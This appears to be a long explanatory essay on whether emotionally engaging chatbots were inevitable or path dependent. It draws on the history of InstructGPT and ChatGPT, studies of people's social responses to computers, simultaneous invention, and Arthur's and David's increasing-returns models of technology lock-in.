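# Was conversational AI inevitable or path dependent?

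## What would have to be true for conversational AI to be inevitable

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are software that people use mainly by exchanging messages with it in ordinary language. Programmers have written chatbots since the 1960s, but they became the best-known form of artificial intelligence only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025 ChatGPT and its two best-known rivals, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, together had billions of monthly users. All three call themselves "I", keep track of earlier messages in a conversation and tend to answer in a friendly tone.

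Many AI systems don't hold conversations. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, and FourCastNet forecasts weather. So it is reasonable to ask whether the chatbot was bound to become the ordinary form of AI, or whether slightly different events would have given the public something else. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "chatbot" and by "bound to".

### From base model to chatbot

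A modern chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. After this first training, the program is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a news article or a forum thread. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting text well involves modelling people. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, the model has to keep track of what each wants and knows.

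The easiest way to get an assistant out of a base model is to prompt it with a transcript. A developer writes a dialogue in which a person asks questions and an "Assistant" answers helpfully, then adds a new question at the end. The model fills in the reply, but it is still only continuing a document. Marks and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that used fourteen sample conversations as the opening.

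Developers want something more dependable than that, so they train the model further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score how much a person would like a given answer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. Training on people's ratings in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred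 the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

The InstructGPT training method does not require conversation. When the contractors sorted a set of the prompts by use, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and only 8.4% were chat. Most of the prompts came from people trying out the models on OpenAI's test page for customers, so the figures are weak evidence of what a wider public would have wanted. OpenAI added dialogue in the next set of training data, for ChatGPT. According to the ChatGPT announcement (OpenAI, 2022), trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the team mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. The rest of the method was nearly the same. OpenAI said the dialogue format let the system answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes.

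The step from instructions to conversation was therefore small and came late. This supports both inevitability, because many developers might have taken such an easy step, and path dependence, because OpenAI could easily have left it out.

### Four features that can come apart

The word "chatbot" covers at least four features, and a product can have some without the rest.

Of the features of conversational AI, input in ordinary language is the most widespread. Text-to-image programs have it too. As the Computer History Museum explains in its exhibition on chatbots, the user describes a scene and gets a picture. Such a program doesn't need a character or a second message.

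In multi-turn dialogue, each message can build on the ones before. The shared computers of the 1960s offered a basic version of this. People typed commands at a terminal and the machine responded almost at once, but the exchange didn't use ordinary language, and neither the person nor the machine used "I".

A persona is the consistent character, speaking as "I", that a chatbot presents. The first ChatGPT had one, but it was hardly that of a friend. OpenAI listed among its faults that it often restated that it was a language model trained by OpenAI.

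Affective design expresses or invites emotion through warmth, reassurance or signs of a relationship. Talking toys have had it for decades. A doll that plays recorded endearments invites affection and has a persona of sorts, but it understands nothing the child says.

Persona and emotion are harder to separate in a language model than the toy and the early ChatGPT might suggest. *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from Anthropic, states that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, so part of the manner is deliberate. But it adds that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default", and that Anthropic would not know how to train an assistant without it. Marks and colleagues describe Claude models expressing joy at finishing a hard task and distress at repeated harmful requests, and they know of nothing in the later training that would directly reward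 this. Their explanation is that a model trained on human writing predicts what a person in the assistant's place would express.

If that is right, some emotional language comes with the training data. But this is one company's account of its own product, and its researchers are unsure how complete it is. Human-like language also need not be warm. One of their examples is a Gemini model that expressed panic while playing Pokémon, which no designer would have added to make it appealing. Developers also have fine control over tone. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes "character training" as further training aimed at a model's traits and manner, which even includes removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data. Showing that a human-like persona was inevitable would therefore not be enough to show that its warmth was.

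### Inevitable from when, and under what description

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposed in *Historical contingency* (1997) to treat inevitability as a matter of degree, where an event is more contingent the more sensitive it is to its initial conditions. According to Maar's *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014), a cause makes an event necessary, in the historian's sense, if it leads to the same type of event even when the surrounding circumstances differ a good deal. If the cause leads to quite different events when the circumstances are nearly alike, the outcome is contingent. Most historical events fall somewhere between the two. A contingent event need not involve chance, since it can have definite causes and still be one that a small change would have prevented.

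Two of Maar's examples differ in how much the outcome depended on one leader. The historian Diane Kunz argued that the United States would have fought much the same war in Vietnam if John Kennedy had lived, so the war depended fairly little on who was president. Mark Almond argued that a more cynical leader than Mikhail Gorbachev would have kept the Soviet Union going for longer, so its collapse depended heavily on him. Much of the dispute about chatbots is over whether their rise depended heavily on what OpenAI did in 2022 or would have happened in much the same way without it.

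How inevitable an outcome was depends on the starting date. It can be thought of as the share of realistic histories from that date onward in which the outcome occurs. Nobody can calculate that share, but considering different dates shows how much it can change. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing had just proposed written conversation as a test of machine thinking, but almost everything else needed for conversational AI was missing. According to the Computer History Museum, language models came to depend on text from the web, chips designed for computer games, and neural networks, an approach that most of the field passed over for decades. Any of these could have come much later. By 2017, all three were in place, and Google researchers had added the transformer, a network design that processes text in parallel and so makes very large models practical. Far fewer realistic histories from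 that point lack a conversational language model, and none do from December 2022, when ChatGPT already existed.

Whether conversational AI was inevitable depends just as much on how the outcome is described. "People will use ordinary language with computers" fits many possible histories. "A warm, first-person assistant is the main way the public meets AI" fits fewer, and "OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November 2022" fewer still. Every history that fits a narrow description also fits the broader one containing it, so the broad outcome is always at least as inevitable as the narrow one, and either side can easily win the argument by choosing the wording. Maar illustrates this with Cleopatra's nose. Mark Antony's decisions may have depended on his passion for her, but the fall of the Roman Republic had several other causes. Ben-Menahem accepts that claims about inevitability are sensitive to their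 wording, but in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016) she holds that they are objective and that evidence can confirm or disconfirm them. That seems right so long as the wording is chosen first and doesn't change.

Philosophers of science have had a similar debate over whether any successful physics would have reached the same results as ours. Kinzel reports in *State of the field* that Ian Hacking placed himself at 2 on a scale where 1 is strongly inevitabilist and 5 is strongly contingentist. Joseph Martin objected that a single scale hides what matters, which is what elements are contingent and on what. His objection also applies to conversational AI. A chatbot's persona may depend on the use of human writing as training material, its release date on one company's willingness to take a risk, and its tone on what raters happened to like.

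Three questions about chatbots are worth separating: whether they would arrive at all, when and from whom, and whether they would stay dominant. Their arrival could have been inevitable even if the date and the company were not. In *Review of Causation in Science*, Farr (2021) discusses a later book by Ben-Menahem and takes from it the example of eyes and wings, stable ends that evolution reaches by contingent routes. Chatbots may be similar. Several developers had built chatbots on large language models before ChatGPT, and most kept them "under wraps", in the Computer History Museum's phrase, while they worked on the faults and risks. This is decent evidence that the arrival of chatbots was less of an accident than the date or the company. It isn't evidence that they would stay dominant, because they could have arrived when they did and remained one kind of AI product among several.

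### A test for open decisions

Arguments of this sort tend not to end. Kinzel finds that in the dispute over science each side can explain away whatever evidence the other collects, and Maar complains that writers of counterfactual history often give no criteria for preferring one imagined outcome to another. It is better to ask the same things of every decision. Comparative-historical sociologists have a useful starting point in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, which defines a critical event as a contingent event that was causally important for a particular outcome. For a decision to count as open in a way that mattered, four questions need the answer yes:

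1. Was another option available, with the means of the time?
2. Did the people deciding seriously consider it?
3. Would taking it have changed the outcome, as described beforehand?
4. Would the change have lasted?

The second question guards against hindsight, because an alternative that looks obvious now is weak evidence of a choice if nobody involved had thought of it. If the answer to the third is no, the decision was real but made little difference, as Kunz believed of the presidency and Vietnam. If a decision passes the first three and fails the fourth, it affected when chatbots came and from whom, but not whether they would come.

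The Treaty of Waitangi is a good test case. Maori chiefs signed it on 6 February 1840 with Captain William Hobson, who was acting for the British crown, and it gave Britain a legal basis for colonising New Zealand. Maar retells the historian Giselle Byrnes's attempt to work out what would have happened without the treaty. Britain could have taken charge of a few sites and left the rest of the country to the Maori. Hobson had seriously considered this option, and had proposed it in 1837, on the model of the British trading posts in India.

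The third answer depends on how we describe the outcome. Byrnes thinks that without the treaty, the most likely result was a patchwork of British and Maori areas, so the treaty did change the form of British rule. But it did not change whether some outside power would colonise part of New Zealand, because she thinks it goes against all the evidence that a country so rich in resources would have escaped.

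It is hardest to say whether the patchwork would have lasted. It might not have, because British settlers were already there, some tribes were already dealing in land, and trading posts in India had grown into an empire. A different decision in 1840 could have changed how British rule began, but the case that the decision mattered over the longer run is much weaker.

### Three positions and a timeline

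On the inevitability view, once computers could handle ordinary language well, nearly every realistic course of events would have led to conversational assistants with a human manner. On the path-dependence view, several designs could have won, and the chatbot's early lead was self-reinforcing, much as the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David argued for older technologies. On the choice view, which Ghosh and colleagues defend, companies chose conversation over workable alternatives because of what they valued, and could have chosen differently.

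Any list of dates makes conversational AI look more inevitable than it may have been, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. Figueroa-Torres (2025), in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, gives most of the early dates but rejects the idea that technology develops independently of society.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Alan Turing proposes written conversation as a test of machine thinking |
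| 1966 | Joseph Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist |
| 1972 | PARRY imitates a patient with schizophrenia |
| 1994 | Michael Mauldin creates Chatterbot for a video game, and the word "chatbot" catches on |
| 2001 | A.L.I.C.E. offers conversation over the web |
| 2008 | Rollo Carpenter launches Cleverbot, which uses pattern recognition to produce its replies |
| 2015 | Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le build a chatbot from film subtitles |
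| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer |
| March 2022 | OpenAI researchers describe InstructGPT |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Late 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together have billions of monthly users |

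## The case that emotionally engaging chatbots were bound to come

The best argument for inevitability doesn't rest on what any one company did. It starts from facts about people and language models, and concludes that many developers, each for their own reasons, would have ended up in much the same place. It has five premises:

1. Ordinary language is the one interface everybody already knows.
2. People treat machines that use language socially, whatever the designers intend.
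3. A model that has learned from human text can play a conversational partner at little extra cost.
4. Competition favours whatever users prefer.
5. Several groups reached the same design within about three years.

They all contain some truth, but a true premise may support only part of the conclusion. An emotionally engaging chatbot combines input in ordinary language, multi-turn dialogue, a persona and affective design. A good reason to expect one of these may not be a reason to expect the others.

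### The interface everybody knows

Most people learn to talk long before they learn to use a menu or a mouse. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, based a forecast on this in March 2016, when he told a conference of software developers that "human language is the new UI [user interface] layer". In the transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson* (2016), he describes a colleague's 80-year-old mother in China who disliked clicking on links and had trouble finding the right apps, but could send text messages. With WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, she could message businesses and bots as well as people she knew. Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) predicted "a world where language will become the new user interface".

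Amir Shevat of Slack, a workplace messaging company, was just as confident. Roach's *A collective biography of chatbots, past and present* quotes him as expecting bots to disrupt the software industry as much as the web and mobile phones had. Both companies wanted developers to build bots for their platforms, so both had a reason to promote bots.

In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* suggests that conversation makes AI easier to use because people can use familiar routines for asking questions and judging answers. This matters more for a language model than for most software because no menu could list everything the model might do.

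But a skill everyone has isn't always the best tool for the job. At the same conference, a Microsoft presenter drew a hiking route on a three-dimensional map with a digital pen, and the software calculated its length as 2.1 miles. Describing the route in words would have taken longer and been less exact. Even the demonstration of bots in Skype relied on visual cards, including one that tracked a cupcake delivery.

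The forecasts also came too early. Roach, writing about three years later, found that most bots did narrow jobs such as ordering coffee or setting up meetings. A defender of inevitability can reply that the bots of 2016 understood too little, and that familiarity only matters once a machine can handle what people say to it. That is fair, but it gives no reason for the machine to have a character. It only supports input in ordinary language, which a search box or an image generator also accepts, and perhaps follow-up questions.

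### Social responses to machines

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, argued in the 1990s that people can't help treating computers as social beings. As Shechtman and Horowitz describe in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Nass and Reeves took a solid finding about how people behave towards each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again.

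The best-known experiment by Nass and colleagues, from 1994, was about politeness. If a teacher asks how the lesson went, most people give a kinder answer than they would give a stranger. The experiment, which Heyselaar (2023) describes in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested whether people treat a computer the same way. Each participant read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer showed everyone a score of eight and praise for its own teaching. Participants then rated it on adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly", some on the same computer and some on an identical one in another room. The program had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I" and never mentioned feelings. Even so, people who answered on the same computer gave it an average rating of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those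 who had changed machines.

Nass and his colleagues also found that people with dominant personalities disliked a computer that phrased its advice timidly, while passive people disliked one that gave the same advice forcefully. Flattery from a computer pleased people as much as praise they knew to be sincere. In all these studies, participants insisted they weren't treating the computer as a person.

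Reeves and Nass explained the results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was alive and usually human, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social signals and had no need to check what was producing them. They concluded that "*all* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". If they were right, no developer could have released a truly impersonal chatbot, because users would have responded to it as if it were a person.

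Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people and found no effect. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. The original comparison had only ten people in each group, so chance could have produced much of the difference. Heyselaar herself attributes the original result to novelty. In the early 1990s people used computers mainly for email and word processing, and one that commented on its own performance was strange to them. She also cautions that participants in 2022 may have assumed the two computers shared data over a network, and so been polite on both. That would fit the scores, since both of her groups rated the computer about as kindly as the polite group of 1994.

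*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still apply to chatbots, because they are new and because they give off richer social signals than a desktop computer. If novelty drives the response, it will fade as people get used to chatbots, which Heyselaar thinks could happen within a generation. If the social signals drive it, it should last, and it may grow as the models improve. The response could therefore help explain why chatbots caught on, but it doesn't guarantee that they will stay dominant.

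Newer studies mostly find that people respond socially to chatbots, but less strongly than they do to each other. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which closely repeated a 2019 study, again found that a human-sounding style gave people a stronger sense of dealing with somebody, though the effects were generally smaller. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal than messages to language-model assistants, but expressed about the same amount of emotion.

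In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested whether people come to feel close to an AI. They had 492 students in Germany spend about 15 minutes trading answers to questions with an unseen partner. Either another student or PaLM 2, a Google language model, had written the partner's answers in advance. Participants rated their closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each showing more overlap than the last. When people knew they were reading an AI's answers to personal questions, their closeness still rose by about one picture. But people felt less close to their partner and wrote shorter replies when they believed the partner was an AI rather than a human.

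What people believed about their partner made a much bigger difference in a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz. They had 130 students discuss which items would help them survive in a desert. Everyone got replies from the same scripts, but some students thought a program was answering and others thought it was a student next door. Those who thought they were talking to a student made an average of 11.9 remarks about the relationship, from compliments to hostility, compared with 2.8 for those who thought they were talking to a program.

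People do respond socially to chatbots, but the "whatever the designers intend" part of the premise is doubtful. The 1994 experiment was good evidence for it because the program had so few human features, but that result failed to replicate. The newer experiments used chatbots that people had given human features. Kleinert and colleagues, for example, asked PaLM 2 to invent six students with biographies and to answer as them. *Vibe Check* (2025) makes the general point that developers can now deliberately design a system's personality and control it through prompts.

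ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, is a better example of an unintended response. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary asked to be left alone with it although she knew how limited it was, and Roach describes Weizenbaum's horror at how readily people became intimate with a program. Yet Weizenbaum had cast it as a therapist, a role that invites people to confide. People's social responses to chatbots give a company a good reason to make its chatbot warm, but the company still has to design it that way.

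### Getting a conversation out of a base model

The 2021 experiment with fourteen sample conversations shows how little work it takes to turn a base model into an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) report in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote the conversations, which total about 4,600 words. They wrote them quickly and didn't tune them against any test. After finishing an answer, the model began the user's next line, as the writer of a transcript would, and the software stopped it there.

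The models also often avoided harmful behaviour, even though the assistant never refused a dangerous request in the 14 example conversations. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the "personality" that the prompt suggested. The assistant in the examples was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the models continued in that character.

The conversational frame also did little to reduce the models' ability. Askell and colleagues tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The sample conversations made the small models worse at programming tasks but made the two largest better. A further round of training could build the prompt's effect into the model, so that developers didn't have to supply the text each time. By 2021, anyone who had a large base model could turn it into a conversational assistant by writing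 a few pages of sample conversation.

The assistant was unfinished. Askell and colleagues worried that a prompted model would seem honest without being so, for example by implying that it could book a flight. Their comparisons also excluded models given no sample conversation, because such models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue.

Base models have to be prompted to hold a conversation, and they can be prompted to do other things just as easily, which counts against the chatbot being inevitable. OpenAI researchers showed in 2020 that a few worked examples were enough to get GPT-3 to translate or answer quiz questions. Given a prompt made of sample summaries, a base model will produce a summary, without an "I" or a second turn of conversation.

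The natural reply is that dialogue is more general than a format like summarisation, because a user can bring any task with text to an assistant and correct it if the first answer is wrong. I find none of the other cheap formats of the time as broad, so a company that wanted a single product for everything had a strong reason to choose conversation.

It had less reason to choose warmth. The assistant was polite because the two people who wrote the examples made it polite, and they could have made it curt. Anthropic's later account, that some emotional language comes from training on human text, weakens this objection but does not remove it.

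### What competition selects

If users prefer human-like chatbots, a company with an impersonal one will lose them to rivals. In *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024) cite research in which human-like responses made people more engaged with dialogue systems. They add that friendly exchanges can lead people to trust a chatbot's answers without good reason. Friendliness could therefore be profitable even if it didn't improve accuracy.

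Maeda and Quan-Haase treat pronouns, affirmations and conversational habits as design features that affect how people judge what they read. This helps explain why warmth might spread, but it also makes it harder to tell what users prefer. If a product shapes its users' trust, their loyalty to it is poor evidence of what they would have chosen from a wider range.

Competition hasn't always favoured a persona, either. Microsoft Office had an animated helper, Clippy, that popped up while people were writing. According to Roach, it enraged many users, and Microsoft dropped it in Office 2007. The British tax authority gave its online assistant a name, Ruth, and a portrait with curly brown hair. Ruth answered 1.8 million queries, and the following year the authority replaced the portrait with a plain window. Neither case is strong evidence, because Clippy's interruptions may have annoyed people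 more than its character did, and some had noticed that Ruth looked like the authority's head of customer service, who was also called Ruth. But they show that a human-like character isn't a commercial advantage in every setting.

Developers also select between versions of a model before any user sees them, often by asking paid raters to compare answers. Askell and colleagues collected about 6,000 such comparisons and found that raters' preference rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed up to 52 billion. They don't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and attribute the plateau to the raters' simple instructions and their incentive to finish quickly. If raters miss a difference like that, they may also miss small differences in accuracy. A pleasant tone is easy to notice, so developers could end up selecting for warmth whether or not users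 value it most.

### Several groups, one design

People have long used simultaneous discovery to argue that inventions are inevitable. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They argued that an invention comes when a culture has the parts for it, so once there are boats and steam engines, somebody will build a steamboat.

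The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that "multiples", his word for such cases, are the normal pattern in science. Many discoveries with a single discoverer look like exceptions only because other researchers gave up when they heard that someone had beaten them to it. On this view, the historical record makes discoveries look more dependent on individuals than they were.

Conversational language models seem to fit. Google described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, Anthropic described its prompted assistant in December 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The others would probably still have produced such models if one of these companies had dropped out.

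The more independent the groups were, the stronger the pattern is as evidence of inevitability. Suppose four teams each have an even chance of building a chatbot within a given period. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them fail is one in sixteen. But if all four need the same earlier breakthrough, and that breakthrough has an even chance of happening, the probability of no chatbot is at least one in two, however many teams try.

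The real groups had a great deal in common. They all used the transformer, which was developed at Google, as were two of the four chatbots. Eight people co-wrote both OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020 and Anthropic's 2021 paper, and Amanda Askell also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. GPT-3 and Anthropic's models were both trained largely on books and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Four chatbots from two closely linked research communities are much weaker evidence of inevitability than four from unconnected groups would be.

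Ogburn and Thomas could answer that their theory predicts shared parts. That is right, but then the argument supports inevitability from about 2020, when the parts existed, and gives little reason to think the outcome was already inevitable in 1950. Researchers who change employers also take with them ideas about what is worth building, so a field can converge on one design because its members have similar tastes, even when another design would have worked as well.

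The designs on the list are also less alike than they look. Google trained Meena on social-media conversations so that it could chat about anything, while Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that would help with tasks. The groups converged on dialogue, but it is much less clear that they converged on a warm manner.

### The likeliest route or the only one

All this could support the strong claim that an emotionally engaging chatbot was the only viable way to bring language models to the public, or the much weaker claim that it was the most likely way.

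One workable alternative is enough to refute the strong claim, and InstructGPT is a good candidate. It followed written instructions without needing a conversation, and OpenAI's customers were using it before ChatGPT existed.

None of the people whose work supports the premises clearly defends the strong claim either. Nadella predicted a great future for human language, but in the same speech he said that building technology involves "design choices, economic choices, and social choices". Reeves and Nass made a universal claim about users, not about products. Anthropic comes closest, but its view that human-like behaviour is the default concerns the persona and does not settle whether that persona would be warm.

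The weaker claim, that chatbots were the most likely outcome, has more support. Microsoft held a version of it for ordinary language, and Anthropic holds one for the persona. But the most likely outcome can be far from inevitable. If chatbots had a 30% chance and each of several alternatives had a smaller one, chatbots would be the most likely outcome but would still not appear in most realistic histories.

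How far the weaker claim can go depends on the feature:

| Premise | Ordinary-language input | Multi-turn dialogue | Persona | Affective design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody knows ordinary language | Strong support | Some | None | None |
| People respond socially to machines | None | None | Some | Some |
| A base model can cheaply play a partner | Strong support | Strong support | Strong support | Some |
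| Competition favours what users prefer | Some | Some | Mixed | Some |
| Several groups reached the same design | Some | Some | Some | Little |

A developer in 2021 who wanted one text assistant for every task had strong reasons to make it conversational, and could give it a persona with little extra work. To make it warm, the developer also had to believe that users would reward warmth, or at least not mind it.

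## The case that an early lead decided the outcome

A developer in 2021 had good reasons to choose conversation, but some reasons are good only because of what other people have already chosen. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. At first, drivers choose more or less at random. If slightly more of them happen to keep left, keeping left becomes safer, others join them, and soon nobody drives on the right. A small event on the first morning, such as a dog running into the road, might have led everyone to drive on the right instead.

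Driving on the left has increasing returns on the island, meaning it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The island's history is also path dependent, because it had two possible end states and early events decided which one it reached. A visitor who saw everyone keeping left would be wrong to conclude that left was the better side. On the path-dependence view, people who conclude that conversation was the best design because chatbots succeeded may be making the same mistake.

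### David's three conditions

Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard to describe three conditions that can make an early lead permanent:

- **Technical interrelatedness.** The parts of a system have to fit each other, as a train's wheels have to fit the track. The value of each part therefore depends on which other parts people already have.
- **Increasing returns.** Each new user makes the system cheaper or more useful for the next one. People rarely take this into account when they choose, because the benefit goes to somebody else.
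- **Investment that is hard to reverse.** People have put money or effort into one option and can't get it back. A skill that took months to learn is a good example.

The economic historian Douglas Puffert explains how hard-to-reverse investment, interrelatedness and increasing returns work together. The investment makes switching expensive for each person. The other two make gradual switching impractical, because whoever moves first is no longer compatible with everyone else. A rapid switch avoids that problem, but it requires many people to agree to move together, which is hard to arrange.

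David also noticed that the conditions can affect the two sides of a market differently. Typewriter makers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so the makers adapted to the typists. Similarly, a chatbot company can replace a text box much more easily than it can change the habits of hundreds of millions of people, so it may keep the text box even if its engineers would prefer something else.

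### The Pólya urn

David compared the process to a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. *History Matters* describes a simple version in which the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

The chance of red on the first draw is one in two. If red comes up, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of red rises to two in three. After a second red, it is three in four. The probability of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, compared with one in eight for three heads from a fair coin.

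Early draws matter far more than late ones. The first draw moves the chance of red from 50% to 67% or 33%. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, another draw moves that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share of red eventually settles, but at the start every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so even someone who knew the rules perfectly couldn't predict the result.

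The simple urn doesn't usually produce a monopoly, however, because it is as likely to end near 50% red as near 99%. Gottfried shows in a dissertation on urn models that the feedback has to be stronger than proportional for one colour to take over. Suppose the chance of drawing each colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. Two reds and one blue then give red a chance of four in five, and three reds and one blue give it nine in ten. With feedback like this, one colour ends up with nearly all the balls.

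Feedback has to be strong to explain why chatbots became the ordinary form of AI. Weak feedback could have given conversation a large share of the market while leaving plenty of room for other designs.

### Arthur's model of two technologies

Arthur's best-known model shows how strong feedback can turn a lead into a monopoly. He recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected his paper on the model over a six-year period before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

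In the model, people arrive one at a time and make one permanent choice between two technologies, A and B. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can advertise it or cut its price. Half the people prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A person's favourite starts with a payoff of 10 and the other technology with 8. Every earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff.

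At first everyone picks their favourite. Suppose the first 100 people include, by chance, 60 who prefer A and 40 who prefer B. B is now worth 10 + 4 = 14 to the next person who prefers B, and A is worth 8 + 6 = 14. If one more person chooses A first, A's value to people who prefer B rises to 14.1, so they choose A too. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead grows with each arrival.

The tipping point depends on how far apart the technologies were in value at the start and how much value each adoption adds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* divides the first by the second, which here gives (10 − 8) / 0.1 = 20. One technology wins for good once it leads by more than 20 adoptions. If people had a weaker preference, with their second choice starting at 9.5 instead of 8, a lead of more than five would be enough. With the original starting values but only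 0.01 added per adoption, the lead would have to exceed 200.

Before the tipping point, the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. By the same mathematics, a technology that leads by five has a 62% chance of winning, and one that leads by ten a 74% chance. Reaching the tipping point takes 441 arrivals on average, so a small early lead helps but is far from decisive.

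Arthur contrasts this with markets where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites fill up, so it ends up sharing the market with other sources. In such markets, the order in which technologies arrive stops mattering.

He also found that small subsidies have no effect after the tipping point. If 100 more people arrive and all take A, A has 161 adopters and B still has 40. A person who prefers B now gets 24.1 from A and 14 from B, so a subsidy of one or two units is too small to make anyone choose B.

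The model is famous as an argument for contingency, but it gives that result only because the two groups are the same size. If more people prefer A, the odds change very quickly:

| Share of people who naturally prefer A | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 84% |
| 55% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 99.98% |

If 60% prefer A, it wins in nearly every possible history, even though the feedback is as strong as before. So an outcome can be inevitable even with increasing returns. If most early users would have preferred conversation anyway, feedback would have made its victory more certain. The path-dependence view can be right only if preferences were close to evenly divided or some event was large enough to outweigh them.

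### How an inferior technology can win

In the model with two groups, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur used different numbers to show that a market can also settle on a technology that is worse for everyone in the long run. In this version, all adopters are alike. If *n* people have already adopted a technology, the next adopter gets a benefit of 10 + 0.1*n* from A or 4 + 0.3*n* from B, so B starts out worse but improves three times as fast.

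The first person chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. The second also chooses A, whose payoff has risen to 10.1 while B's is still 4. Nobody ever tries B, so it never improves. Yet B would have caught up after 30 adoptions, when either choice would have a payoff of 13. If 100 people adopt A, their payoffs total 1,495. If they had all adopted B, the total would have been 1,885, about a quarter more.

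A would be the better choice if only 50 people were ever going to adopt either technology, because the early adopters of B do so badly that its total doesn't overtake A's until the 62nd adopter. Whether the market has made a mistake therefore depends on how large it becomes, which the first adopters may have no way of knowing.

This example is also an odd way to show the power of small events, because everyone has the same preferences and A wins whatever order they arrive in. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), point out that Arthur acknowledged this. In the model with two groups, the outcome depends on chance but isn't clearly worse. The worse outcome comes from the model with identical adopters, where chance plays no part. David argues more generally, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that path dependence is neither necessary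 nor sufficient for a market to fail. So showing that chatbots won by accident and showing that they are a bad design would take separate evidence.

### Foresight and ownership

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of path dependence, object on theoretical grounds that the adopters in Arthur's model are strangely passive. They argue that in real markets people look ahead, and companies make money by persuading them to choose the better product.

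Suppose a company owns B, and nobody has yet adopted A. The first adopter of B needs a subsidy of 6 units to do as well as with A. The second needs 5.7, the third 5.4, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, for a total of 63 units. B's payoff without a subsidy then equals A's starting payoff of 10, and each further adoption raises it. If the company charges later adopters nearly all the extra value they get from B, it recovers the subsidies by about the 41st adopter and makes a profit on each one after that.

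An owner of A could offer subsidies too, but B's owner can afford to spend more because B creates more value in a large market. Liebowitz and Margolis compare this to two landowners who each want to attract businesses to a new town. The one with the more promising site can offer the first arrivals cheap leases and recover the cost from higher rents later.

This strategy is much more expensive if it starts late. Once 100 people have taken A, A's payoff is 20, and the owner of B has to subsidise the next 54 adopters by a total of about 435 units, nearly seven times the original cost. The subsidy may still be worth paying if enough people have yet to choose, but the owner needs much more money and has to wait longer for a return.

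Foresight could help people choose the better technology even without a subsidy. Arthur assumed that each person's payoff depends only on how many people adopted before them. For many technologies, early adopters also benefit when others join later. This fits chatbots better, since a company can improve the product for all its users at once. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if everyone knows the payoffs and knows that more than 30 people will adopt, everyone can see that B is better and choose it.

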